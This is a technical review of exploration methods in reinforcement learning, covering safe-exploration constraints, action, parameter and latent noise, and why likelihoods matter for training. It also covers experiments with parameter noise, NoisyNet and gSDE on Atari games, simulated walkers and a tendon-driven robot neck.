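# Exploring in parameter, latent or prompt space to keep learned behaviour within constraints

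## Exploration, constraints and policy likelihoods

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps each state to an action, such as joint positions to motor commands in a robot, or a prompt to text in a language model. One run of the policy from start to finish is called a rollout. Each rollout earns some reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that later rollouts earn more. The algorithm has no right answers to copy, so it learns only from the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. As Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that visits only a small part of its environment therefore ends up making worse decisions than it could have.

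A policy must sometimes explore, which means trying something other than what currently looks best. A robot arm that has found one clumsy way to lift a cup will keep repeating it unless something makes it try another grip. Exploration usually comes from randomness, but random trials include bad ones, and on a real robot a bad trial can break a part or hit a person.

Several families of methods try to limit the harm by randomising the policy's weights, an internal input vector (a latent) or a prompt, rather than the action directly. Other methods reshape the set of actions so that the policy cannot choose a forbidden one.

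### What safe exploration asks for

Safe reinforcement learning in general requires the final policy to obey the constraints, while safe exploration also applies them to the policies used during learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe, so that no interaction with the environment ever breaks a constraint. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where J_c is the expected total cost of policy π_n and d is a safety budget. Both tolerate poor reward during learning but not an unsafe episode. Yang and colleagues' rule is stricter because it must hold at every step, whereas a budget on expected cost leaves room for single costly steps.

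Neither demand can be met without prior knowledge, because the only way to find out that a move is unsafe would be to make it. Yang and colleagues assume a rough model that gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states that is sure to contain the true one. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy, obtained from old data or a simulator, that already satisfies the constraint. Their algorithm lets the learning policy act as long as the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come under the cautious policy, stays below d. Past that point, the cautious policy takes over. They prove safety in every episode with high probability, under assumptions that include known limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change.

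Much of this effort is unnecessary where an accurate simulator exists, because crashes in simulation do no harm. The problem arises when a policy learns on the real system, even if it did most of its training in simulation.

### Four kinds of bound

People may mean different bounds by keeping behaviour "within constraints", and a method that enforces one may not help enforce another.

The simplest constraint is a bound on single actions. In each state, the policy may choose only from a set of feasible actions, as when two motors share one power supply. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) addresses this setting. If the set is known, a controller can check an action before executing it.

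A bound on visited states is harder because it requires looking ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away has not yet hit it, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Yang and colleagues handle this with a feasible zone, which is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone satisfies the constraint, and every next state possible under the model has at least one action that keeps the policy in the zone, so a policy that stays there can always continue safely.

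*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several mathematical forms of state constraint. One limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Another limits the probability that an episode contains any such visit. The strictest requires a cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a low limit on the expected number also limits the probability. The reverse does not hold, because one episode can contain many violations.

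Next comes distance from demonstrated behaviour. Many policies start as imitations of recorded behaviour, and their designers want them to stay near it. The common yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_β) = E over a ~ π of [log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s)]

Here π is the new policy and π_β the demonstrated one. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and infinite when π gives probability to actions that π_β never takes. A tight limit on it can rule out even a policy that takes only demonstrated actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, gives the example of demonstrations that choose uniformly at random. With 1,000 possible actions, a policy that always takes the best one has a KL divergence from the demonstrations of log 1000, about 6.9, although they include that action too. The tutorial's alternative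 is to keep the policy within the support of the data, meaning the actions that are likely under the demonstrations, and to let it concentrate on any of them.

*ReFORM* (Zhang, So et al., 2026) proves that a policy with finite KL divergence stays inside the support, but that a policy inside the support can have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. The paper defines the support as every action with nonzero density. That works for the proof, but it excludes no actions for a Gaussian, whose density is nonzero everywhere, so in practice the support has to mean the actions that are likely, in a looser sense. Neither KL divergence nor support measures whether a policy respects the physical constraint, because if the demonstrators sometimes overloaded the power supply, overloading it counts as demonstrated behaviour.

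The last bound is on mechanical wear, which depends on how actions change from one step to the next. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, observed that independent noise at every step makes real robots shake, and they had to stop a run on a tendon-driven robot early because the noise was damaging it. One answer is sturdier hardware. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for learning research, lists motors, gearboxes and structural parts among the things that must tolerate exploration. Another answer is smoother noise, in which each value resembles the one before. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, compare it with independent ("white") noise that has the same distribution at any single step. When they drove a simulated robot arm with pure noise for 50 steps at a time, average jerk, measured as the squared second difference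 of successive actions, fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with strongly correlated "red" noise.

However, the same change sent the gripper much further from its start, an average of 61.4 cm instead of 24.5 cm. López and Cruz warn that correlated noise can push a robot against the edges of its workspace. Exploration that is easier on the motors may therefore be more likely to violate limits on the robot's state.

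### Where the randomness enters

Write μ(s) for the action that the policy would take in state s without exploration. Action noise adds a fresh random vector at every step:

a = μ(s) + ε

Parameter noise adds the random vector to the policy's weights θ, usually once at the start of an episode:

a = μ(s; θ + ε)

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) stress in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* that if the perturbation is kept fixed during an episode, the policy takes the same action whenever the same state recurs. According to Amin and colleagues, fresh noise tries many variations in one episode but can amount to an aimless random walk, while a fixed perturbation tries only one variation and shows its long-term effect.

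Action noise, unlike parameter noise, can also produce movements that the policy could never learn to repeat. Suppose the policy's output is a weight multiplied by the distance from a target position. At the target, the output stays zero however the weight is perturbed, but action noise still moves the robot.

In latent exploration a second network, the decoder, turns a latent z into an action:

a = Dec(s, z)

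The decoder has usually learned from demonstrations, with latents z drawn from a fixed prior such as a standard Gaussian. Exploration then means choosing different values of z. If the search stays among latents that were common in training, the actions should resemble the demonstrations. *ReFORM* trains its decoder on latents from a bounded ball and restricts the search to that ball. Exploration can work similarly in a language model with frozen weights, where the search varies the prompt and the model generates text from it.

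A constrained action parameterization leaves the policy free to output any vector u and passes it through a function whose every output is allowed:

a = h(s, u)

A policy can satisfy the constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 1 by exploring over unconstrained variables u1 and u2, then setting a1 = u1 and a2 = 1 − u1 − exp(u2). The sum is then 1 − exp(u2), which is below 1 for any u, so exploration noise on u cannot break the limit. Projecting a forbidden action onto the nearest allowed one, or truncating the policy's distribution at the boundary, also keeps actions within the limit.

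### A worked example

If the policy's mean action in some state is (0.4, 0.4), the sum is 0.8, which satisfies the constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 1. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to each coordinate gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The limit is then only 0.47 standard deviations above the mean, so a single draw breaks it with probability about 0.32.

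Suppose the robot visits this state ten times in an episode. It can draw fresh noise at each visit, or draw noise once and reuse it.

| Ten visits to the same state | Fresh noise each time | One draw per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one violation | 98% | 32% |
| Expected number of violations | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Probability that all ten visits violate | about 1 in 90,000 | 32% |
| Average jerk per coordinate, if the visits are consecutive | 0.54 | 0 |

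Fixed noise concentrates the violations in fewer episodes without reducing their total number. Whether that helps depends on the constraint. If at most half of all episodes may contain a violation, fixed noise meets the limit and fresh noise does not. Neither meets a limit of three violations per episode on average. Fixed noise ruins about a third as many episodes if the first violation breaks the robot, but it does not reduce the total damage if each violation adds a little. It reduces jerk in either case.

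The 32% is also a best case for parameter noise. When an episode passes through ten different states, the same weight change shifts the action differently in each. If each state has a 32% risk of violation, the probability of at least one violation in the episode can only be higher.

### Why algorithms need the likelihood

Many training algorithms rest on the policy gradient. With J for the expected return (the total reward of a rollout), the formula is

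∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)]

The policy likelihood π(a|s) is the probability, or probability density, that the policy assigns to action a in state s. Moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes that action more likely. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Actions that turn out better than average therefore become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely.

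The calculation is easy for Gaussian action noise. In the example, the action (0.6, 0.3) differs from the mean by (0.2, −0.1). The gradient with respect to the mean is that difference divided by the variance, 0.09. If the action led to a good result, the update moves the mean towards it.

Likelihoods matter again when an algorithm reuses data, because after an update the stored actions come from an older policy. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each action by the importance ratio, which is the action's likelihood under the policy in training divided by its likelihood under the policy that produced it. If the mean in the example moves from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4), the density of (0.6, 0.3) rises from 1.34 to 1.58, so the ratio is 1.18 and the action counts for 18% more.

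Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) maximizes the average of the ratio times the advantage while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Plappert and colleagues set that limit at 0.01 per update. The shift of the mean just described has a KL divergence of 0.056, so TRPO would reject an update that shifted the mean this much in every state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits its updates using the same ratio, and soft actor-critic (SAC) needs log π(a|s) to reward the policy for staying random.

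Some algorithms can learn from stored actions without knowing how probable those actions were. Amin and colleagues give the example of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Unusual kinds of noise are therefore easiest to add to these algorithms.

### What hidden noise does to it

Once the noise sits in the weights, the likelihood of an action is no longer a simple formula. Many different draws could have produced the same action, and one has to average over all of them:

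p(a|s) = ∫ p(a|s, θ) p(θ) dθ

When a policy explores by adding noise to its parameters θ, the probability of an action is a marginal likelihood, an integral over all values of θ. For a network with a million weights, that integral has a million dimensions. Exploring in latent space leads to the same kind of integral, with the latent z in place of θ. In some cases the integral has a closed form. *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, restricts the noise to the last internal layer, which feeds the action through a linear map. Gaussian noise stays Gaussian under a linear map, so the action density can still be calculated exactly. Noise deeper in the network generally leaves the density unknown.

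A second difficulty is that actions within an episode can be dependent. With one draw per episode, the ten actions in the worked example are identical. Each has a Gaussian density on its own, but multiplying the ten densities would wrongly treat the actions as independent draws. Knowing p(a|s) at each step is therefore not enough to get the likelihood of the episode.

An algorithm can avoid both problems by using the likelihood of what it actually chose and treating everything after that choice as part of the environment. If it chose a set of weights, it can learn a distribution over weights and use the likelihood of the set it drew. The network, the robot and the world together then become a black box that returns a score. The drawback is that a whole episode yields only one choice and one score. Plappert and colleagues compromise for TRPO by recording the sampled weights and computing log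 π(a|s, θ) given those weights, which replaces the integral with an average over the samples. This works only if the policy's actions are still partly random once the weights are fixed.

In *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) freeze a deterministic decoder and let the policy choose its latent input z. The policy treats z as its action, so log π(z|s) is an ordinary Gaussian formula. They prove that the resulting gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient for the policy and decoder combined. They also show that limiting the change in the distribution of latents limits the change in the distribution of decoded actions, because passing two distributions through the same decoder cannot move them further apart. Both results hold only while the decoder stays fixed.

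*π_RL* (2025) applies a related idea to robot policies that build an action from noise in many small steps. The likelihood of the final action is intractable, but the likelihood of the whole chain of steps is a product of known terms, so the method uses that likelihood for training.

These substitutes are enough for training, but they do not recover the likelihood of the action itself, so they give no direct way to compute the KL divergence between such a policy's actions and a demonstrator's. They also do not make the actions safer, because a decoder treated as part of the environment can still output (0.7, 0.7).

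### Three questions for any method

A guarantee about constraints during training has to specify the kind of bound, the prior knowledge it depends on, and whether it holds at every step, with high probability or only on average. A low number of violations in an experiment is evidence, but not a guarantee. In the worked example, Gaussian action noise provides no guarantee, while the function h keeps every action within the limit, provided the limit is correct.

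The relevant measure is sample efficiency, the amount of interaction with the environment a method needs to reach a given performance. Demonstrations and simulator runs should be counted too, since a method can look efficient because most of the learning happened in an earlier stage.

The exploration method determines which of the policy's choices have a probability that can be computed. With action noise, one can compute the probability of the action. With a frozen decoder, one can usually compute the probability of the latent but not of the action. The function h in the example is invertible, so one can compute both. Subtracting u2 from the log-density of u gives the log-density of the action.

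## Noise on all of a network's weights: the 2017 experiments

Early work on parameter noise used policies with few weights, often simple linear ones. In 2017 Plappert and colleagues extended it to deep networks and tested it with three algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate, which suits video games with a few joystick moves. DDPG trains one network to output a continuous action and a second to estimate that action's value. TRPO learns a policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution.

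### From weight noise to action noise

At the start of an episode, the algorithm copies the policy's weights θ and adds noise to the copy:

θ̃ = θ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

The perturbed copy chooses every action until the episode ends, while training updates the clean weights. A single number, σ, sets the size of the noise for the whole network.

A single σ does not naturally suit every layer, because some layers react more strongly to noise than others and a disturbance in an early layer can grow on its way to the output. Plappert and colleagues therefore use layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread. *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), an OpenAI post by the same researchers, explains that this keeps the next layer's inputs in roughly the usual range.

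The right σ also changes as the network learns, and it is hard to guess what a given σ will do to behaviour. The researchers dealt with both problems by setting a target for the change in the actions and letting σ follow. For DDPG, the distance between the clean policy π and the perturbed policy π̃ is

d = √( (1/n) Σ_i E_s[(π(s)_i − π̃(s)_i)²] )

Here n is the number of action coordinates, and E_s is an average over a batch of stored states. The algorithm multiplies σ by 1.01 if d is below a threshold δ, and otherwise divides σ by 1.01. Setting δ to 0.2 makes the typical deviation about the same as that of Gaussian action noise with standard deviation 0.2.

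DQN chooses among discrete actions, so its distance is a KL divergence between action probabilities. Its usual exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability p. The matching threshold is δ = −log(1 − p + p/|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. This is the KL divergence between always taking the best action and taking a random action with probability p instead. With 18 actions and p = 0.1, δ is about 0.099. For TRPO, Plappert and colleagues use the algorithm's own trust region to keep the perturbed policy close to the clean one.

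In early runs with DQN, according to OpenAI, perturbing the network's value estimates was sometimes so disruptive that the agent kept repeating one action, so the researchers gave the network a separate output for the policy. They later found they could do without it, probably because they had since changed how they rescaled the noise.

### The scale rule in numbers

The rule adjusts σ slowly. If the noise is twice as strong as it should be, halving σ takes 70 updates, because 1.01 to the power of 70 is about 2. On Atari games, where σ is updated every 50 steps, this takes 3,500 steps, and the perturbed policy keeps acting throughout. Once σ reaches the right level, it fluctuates around that level.

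More importantly for constraints, d is an average over the batch, so it can stay low even when one action breaks a limit. For example, a policy might have one weight, a = wx, where w = 0.05 and the action must stay below 1. The batch holds 100 states, with x = 1 in 99 of them and x = 10 in the last. If the noise adds 0.14 to the weight, the action rises from 0.05 to 0.19 in the 99 states and from 0.5 to 1.9, well over the limit, in the last. But d is only 0.197, just under a threshold of 0.2, so the rule makes the noise stronger.

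In a batch of N states with one-dimensional actions, the action in a single state can deviate by as much as δ√N without pushing d past the threshold. With 100 states and δ = 0.2, that is 2.0, or ten times the threshold. States outside the batch do not count towards d, and exploration is likely to reach some of them. The rule therefore controls the overall amount of exploration but does not bound the worst action.

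### How the method avoids the marginal likelihood

DQN and DDPG are off-policy algorithms, meaning that they can learn from actions that a different policy chose. They store each step as a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. DQN then moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The probability of the stored action appears nowhere in this target, so the perturbed policy can collect data for the clean one without any likelihood calculation.

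TRPO is on-policy and does need likelihoods, which it computes given the recorded perturbation. The distribution of ε does not depend on θ, so the gradient of the expected return can move inside the average over perturbations, and N samples give the estimate

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t; θ + σε_i) · R_t

where R_t is the reward from step t onwards in the episode that used ε_i. Once the perturbation is known, as Amin and colleagues note, the actions are conditionally independent, and the likelihood of the episode factors into a product as usual.

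Sampling, however, makes the gradient estimate vary with the perturbations drawn. *Deep Coherent Exploration For Continuous Control* (Zhang and van Hoof, 2021) compared sampling with exact integration on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for last-layer noise, where both are possible. Exact integration gave less variable gradients at all six stages of training that were checked.

### What the experiments found

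Plappert and colleagues trained DQN on 21 Atari games, with three random seeds per game and 40 million frames per run. Parameter noise often beat ε-greedy, especially in games that reward consistent behaviour, such as the racing game Enduro, and did about as well in the rest. The agents with parameter noise still took a random action 1% of the time, in case a perturbed policy got stuck. They also outscored evolution strategies, which search over weights using only the total score of each episode, on 15 of the 21 games with a twenty-fifth of the frames. This is good evidence that parameter noise is more sample-efficient than pure weight search, but three seeds are few for judging small differences from ε-greedy.

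In continuous control, parameter noise gave the clearest gain with DDPG on HalfCheetah. With the other kinds of noise, the agent learned to flip onto its back and wiggle forward, and never got past this local optimum. With parameter noise, it began similarly but then found a proper gait. OpenAI reports that after 20 episodes the agent scored around 3,000 with parameter noise and around 1,500 with action noise. Noise correlated over time did not get the agent out of the local optimum, so smoothness alone does not explain the gain.

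On two other walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, DDPG with parameter noise did about as well as the alternatives, including DDPG with no noise. These tasks reward every bit of forward movement and apparently need little exploration. With TRPO, parameter noise made results on Walker2d vary less between random seeds.

The methods differed more on tasks with rare rewards. On sparse versions of a cart-pole and a mountain-car task, DDPG learned a successful policy only with parameter noise. On a sparse HalfCheetah task, DDPG with parameter noise found some reward but did not learn to run. Every variant failed on a task where a swimmer gathers objects.

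A toy problem helps explain the successes. The agent starts near the left end of a chain of states and can step left or right. The reward is 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end. If the chain has 20 states and an episode lasts 29 steps, an agent that steps left or right with equal probability reaches the right end in fewer than one episode in a thousand. If noise on the weights happens to make the network choose right in every state, the agent reaches the right end every time. Parameter noise solved such chains in fewer episodes than ε-greedy, and also beat bootstrapped DQN, a more computationally demanding method that trains several value estimates side by side.

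Plappert and colleagues caution that this chain suits their method, because the best action is the same in every state. Random weights are much less likely to produce the right action in each of many different states. Montezuma's Revenge requires this, since the player must climb, jump and dodge in the right order before earning any points, and parameter noise scored zero on it.

### Learning the noise: NoisyNet

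In the same month, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, presented a method that learns the scale of the noise. In a NoisyNet, each noisy weight has the form

w = μ + σ · ε

and gradient descent adjusts both μ and σ, separately for every weight. To save computation, the DQN version draws one random number per input and one per output of a layer and multiplies them in pairs. A layer with 512 inputs and 18 outputs then needs 530 random numbers instead of 9,234.

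NoisyNet-DQN draws new noise before every action, so it lacks the consistency across an episode that Plappert and colleagues wanted. The NoisyNet version of A3C, an on-policy algorithm, keeps the noise fixed for a rollout of several steps. Like the TRPO method, it uses likelihoods conditional on that noise.

Fortunato and colleagues tested three algorithms on 57 Atari games with three seeds each, using 200 million frames for DQN and 320 million for A3C. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100.

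| Algorithm | Median scaled score, without → with NoisyNet | Points in Montezuma's Revenge, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 → 123 | 2 → 3 |
| Dueling DQN | 132 → 172 | 0 → 57 |
| A3C | 80 → 94 | 14 → 4 |

A human scores 4,753 points in Montezuma's Revenge, so all six results are negligible. Scores fell in some other games, such as Hero, where DQN dropped from 15,176 points to 6,246. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall gain may come from easier optimisation, since the noise changes the loss function as well as the behaviour.

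Training can increase the noise as well as shrink it. In NoisyNet-DQN, the noise in the last layer shrank in all five games examined, but the noise in the layer before it grew in three of the five. This makes NoisyNet less suited to keeping behaviour within limits than the scale rule of Plappert and colleagues, which at least lets the designer choose an average deviation in the actions. NoisyNet has no such target, and its noise can grow wherever that lowers the training loss.

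A later test on Atari did not reproduce the large gains of 2017. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several exploration methods to Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, and trained each for 200 million frames. On mostly easy games, NoisyNet consistently matched ε-greedy and occasionally beat it, which made it the steadiest method they tried.

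### Constraints, and the record in control since

Neither 2017 paper measured constraint violations. Both report only scores or returns from games and simulators, which leave out a lot. On HalfCheetah, for example, all of the DDPG agents would have broken a rule against falling over, including the one with parameter noise, which would have broken it early in training.

More recent theory adds constraints. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats action noise and weight noise within one constrained problem. In its form of weight noise, the algorithm learns a distribution over weights and draws a policy from it, so the policy itself can be deterministic.

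Judged by returns alone, parameter noise has a mixed record in control. *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) reports failing to reproduce Plappert and colleagues' HalfCheetah results with the released code. Zhang and van Hoof compared both 2017 methods with ordinary action noise on simulated control tasks, using ten seeds and a million steps per run. Both methods did poorly when combined with PPO. PPO stops updating once the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one reaches a set limit, and the noisy policies reached that limit after fewer updates, so they learned more slowly. The rule that sets the noise scale σ also behaved erratically, with σ dropping fast and three of the ten seeds far from the others.

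Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, ran a similar comparison on five algorithms, also with ten seeds. With the on-policy algorithms A2C and PPO, both 2017 methods usually fell below the baseline. With DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), they helped little or not at all, and in some tasks did worse than Gaussian action noise. Saglam and Kozat attribute the on-policy failures partly to the methods' being designed for Atari, but Plappert and colleagues tested continuous control from the start, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

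These comparisons have weaknesses. Each comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the second took its initial noise scales from the first. In Zhang and van Hoof's tests with A2C and PPO, the action-noise baseline also began with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the agents with weight noise had only 0.1 of action noise in addition to the weight noise. The comparisons are still better evidence than the more favourable claim in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) that weight noise held fixed for an episode has consistently matched or beaten action noise in continuous control. That claim comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not from a new experiment.

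Parameter noise has therefore remained an option in control without becoming the standard. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still uses adaptive parameter noise with DDPG, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) explores with Gaussian action noise. Other methods make exploration consistent over time by correlating the action noise from one step to the next. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* recommends pink noise, which is halfway between white and red noise, as the default for continuous control. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) tests a schedule of correlated noise modelled on babies' movements.

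Researchers who kept working on weight noise mostly tried to make it more selective. Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* that equal noise in every direction is inefficient when a network has so many weights. They kept the scale rule but biased the noise towards directions that had earned high returns, which helped in tasks with sparse rewards.

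Zhang and van Hoof used A2C on HalfCheetah to compare a NoisyNet with noise in every layer to one with noise only in the last. The second earned considerably higher returns, which surprised them because they had chosen the last layer mainly to keep the mathematics tractable. One explanation they offer is that the effect of lower-layer noise on the actions is unknown, so perturbing every layer may cause uncontrollable changes.

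## Noise on a network's last layer: a tendon-driven robot and simulated muscles

The last layer is a convenient place for weight noise, because the layer is usually linear and the noise's effect on the actions is easy to calculate. Generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which Raffin and colleagues presented in 2020, perturbs this layer to make exploration smooth enough for real robots. Lattice, a later extension, also correlates the noise across motors or muscles, following the coordination the policy has already learned.

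### Two hours on a robot's neck

The main hardware test of gSDE used David, a humanoid robot with a flexible neck that four tendons bend. The policy had to bring the neck to a target pose, defined by three angles and one position. Thirty times a second, it received the tendon lengths, the tendon forces, the current pose and the target, and chose how much to change the force in each tendon. Each episode lasted at most five seconds. The learning algorithm was SAC, which reuses old data and so needs much less interaction than PPO.

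Raffin and colleagues had to stop the run with independent action noise on this neck because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons, which rub on their bearings, and would eventually have broken them. With gSDE, they trained on the same neck for two hours, or at most 216,000 steps at 30 decisions a second.

The researchers also clipped the neck's tendon forces to between 10 and 40 N and let the policy change a force by no more than 5 N per step. They describe these limits as part of the task, so the damage in the first run presumably happened within them. A force that alternates between 20 and 25 N at every step stays within both limits but still rubs the tendon back and forth on its bearing. gSDE reduced this wear, but its Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so only the clip guarantees that the forces stay within range.

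Raffin and colleagues compared the resulting controller with two others. One was trained using SAC with independent noise and a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from the commands. The other was an existing controller built on a physical model of the neck.

| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
| SAC with low-pass filter | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
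| Model-based | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

The errors vary so much along the test trajectory that the three controllers are about equally precise. Jitter here means the average change from one time step to the next. The researchers measured it on the finished controllers, so it does not show how much the exploration strained the tendons. The filtered policy also trained for two hours on the neck, so gSDE was not the only way to protect the neck. gSDE's advantage was a smoother final controller without a hand-designed filter.

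With the same method, an elastic four-legged robot learned to walk in about eight hours of interaction, and a radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track in less than half an hour. Smooth noise protects the motors, but a robot can still fall. Episodes ended when the walking robot fell or left its area, or when the car's safety driver had to step in.

### Why the action stays Gaussian

Let x(s) be the outputs of the last hidden layer in state s, usually called features. The final layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W to give the action. gSDE adds a random matrix Θ to W:

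a = (W + Θ) x(s)

Each entry Θ_ji is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_ji. The j-th coordinate of the action is then

a_j = μ_j(s) + Σ_i Θ_ji x_i(s)

where μ_j(s) is the action without noise. In a given state the features are fixed numbers, so the sum just adds up independent Gaussians with different scales. Such a sum is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances:

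a_j ~ N( μ_j(s), Σ_i σ_ji² x_i(s)² )

For example, if every σ is 0.1 and the features are 1 and 2, the variance is 0.01 × (1 + 4) = 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. In another state, where the features are 3 and 4, the standard deviation is 0.5. The amount of noise therefore depends on the state, even when the σ values stay the same.

Because the density has a closed form, a policy-gradient algorithm can use it directly and also learn the σ values. If an action lies more than one standard deviation from the mean and turns out well, the update increases the noise. One can also compute the KL divergence between two such policies in any state. On the neck, these formulas describe the command before it is clipped.

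Noise deeper in the network loses this property. Even a purely linear network with noise in two layers has an output of the form

a = (w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁)s

which contains the product ε₁ε₂, and the product of two Gaussians is not Gaussian. Nonlinear layers distort the noise even if only one layer is noisy. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of all draws give an output of exactly zero, and the average output rises from 0 to about 0.4. One can still write down the distribution for a single unit. A real network combines hundreds of them and may pass the result through further layers, and there is then generally no usable formula for the density of the action.

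gSDE builds on an older method, state-dependent exploration, which multiplied the noise matrix by the raw state and kept it for a whole episode. Raffin and colleagues replaced the state with the features, so that the method also works with images, and they draw a new matrix every n steps. Setting n to 1 gives independent noise at every step, and setting it to the episode length restores the older schedule. Values in between trade smoothness against variety.

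### When the noise lasts several steps

The Gaussian formula is correct for each step on its own, but holding the matrix Θ for several steps makes the actions dependent, as with any noise that stays fixed. For one action coordinate, the covariance between the deviations at steps t and t′ is

K(t, t′) = Σ_i σ_i² x_i(s_t) x_i(s_t′)

In an example with two steps, σ is 0.3 for both weights, and the features are (1, 0) at the first step and (0.8, 0.6) at the second. The deviation at each step then has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between the two deviations is 0.8.

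| Deviations from the mean action | Product of the two densities | Joint density |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3, then +0.3 | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| +0.3, then −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The product is the same for both sequences, although the first has 85 times the density of the second. If the features were identical at both steps, the second sequence would be impossible, but the product would still be 0.65.

The joint likelihood is a multivariate Gaussian density with covariance K, as long as the steps do not outnumber the features. With more steps than features, the earlier deviations completely determine the later ones, so the sequence has no ordinary density. gSDE as published uses only the density of each step.

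This causes little trouble for SAC, which learns from stored actions without needing their likelihood. When SAC updates the policy, it draws a new noise matrix for each batch of stored states and averages a separate term for each state, so it needs only single-step densities. PPO, by contrast, computes importance ratios for the actions it took, and these single-step ratios ignore the dependence between actions. Raffin and colleagues found that the choice of n mattered greatly for PPO but much less for SAC. They attribute the failures at large n to too little exploration during long episodes. Ignoring this dependence in the likelihoods may also contribute, but their experiments do not separate the two causes.

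The mismatch disappears within a hold if the algorithm treats the whole hold as one decision. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) does this with SAC and gSDE for simulated muscle-driven bodies. The policy sets the parameters of a stretch reflex each time a foot lands or leaves the ground, and once in between. The reflex then drives the muscles until the next decision. The noise stays constant over that interval but enters the training data only once.

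### Smoothness against return in simulation

To compare kinds of noise, Raffin and colleagues define a continuity cost:

C = 100 · E[ ((a_{t+1} − a_t) / Δ_max)² ]

Here Δ_max is the full range of the action. The cost is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one limit to the other at every step. It is measured during training as a proxy for wear. A cost of 3.6 corresponds to a typical jump of 19% of the range, and a cost of 2.2 to a jump of 15%.

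They trained SAC on four walking tasks in the PyBullet simulator, with ten runs of a million steps for each kind of noise. The correlated noise was an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each value drifts from the one before, and the parameter noise was the adaptive method of Plappert and colleagues. Each cell gives the average return, then the continuity cost during training.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
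|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2562 / 2.6 | 2600 / 2.0 | 1661 / 1.8 | 2216 / 1.8 |
| Independent | 2994 / 4.8 | 3394 / 5.1 | 2434 / 3.6 | 2225 / 3.6 |
| Correlated | 2692 / 2.9 | 2849 / 2.3 | 2200 / 2.1 | 2089 / 2.0 |
| Parameter noise | 2834 / 2.9 | 3294 / 2.1 | 1685 / 2.2 | 2294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2850 / 4.1 | 3459 / 3.9 | 2646 / 2.4 | 2341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2970 / 3.5 | 3160 / 3.5 | 2476 / 2.0 | 2324 / 2.3 |
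| gSDE, whole episode | 2741 / 3.1 | 3044 / 2.6 | 2503 / 1.8 | 2267 / 2.2 |

The advantage of gSDE is clearest on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Parameter noise cut the cost from 3.6 to 2.2, but also the return from 2434 to 1685, about the same as with no noise. With n = 8, gSDE cut the cost to 2.4 and still had the highest average return.

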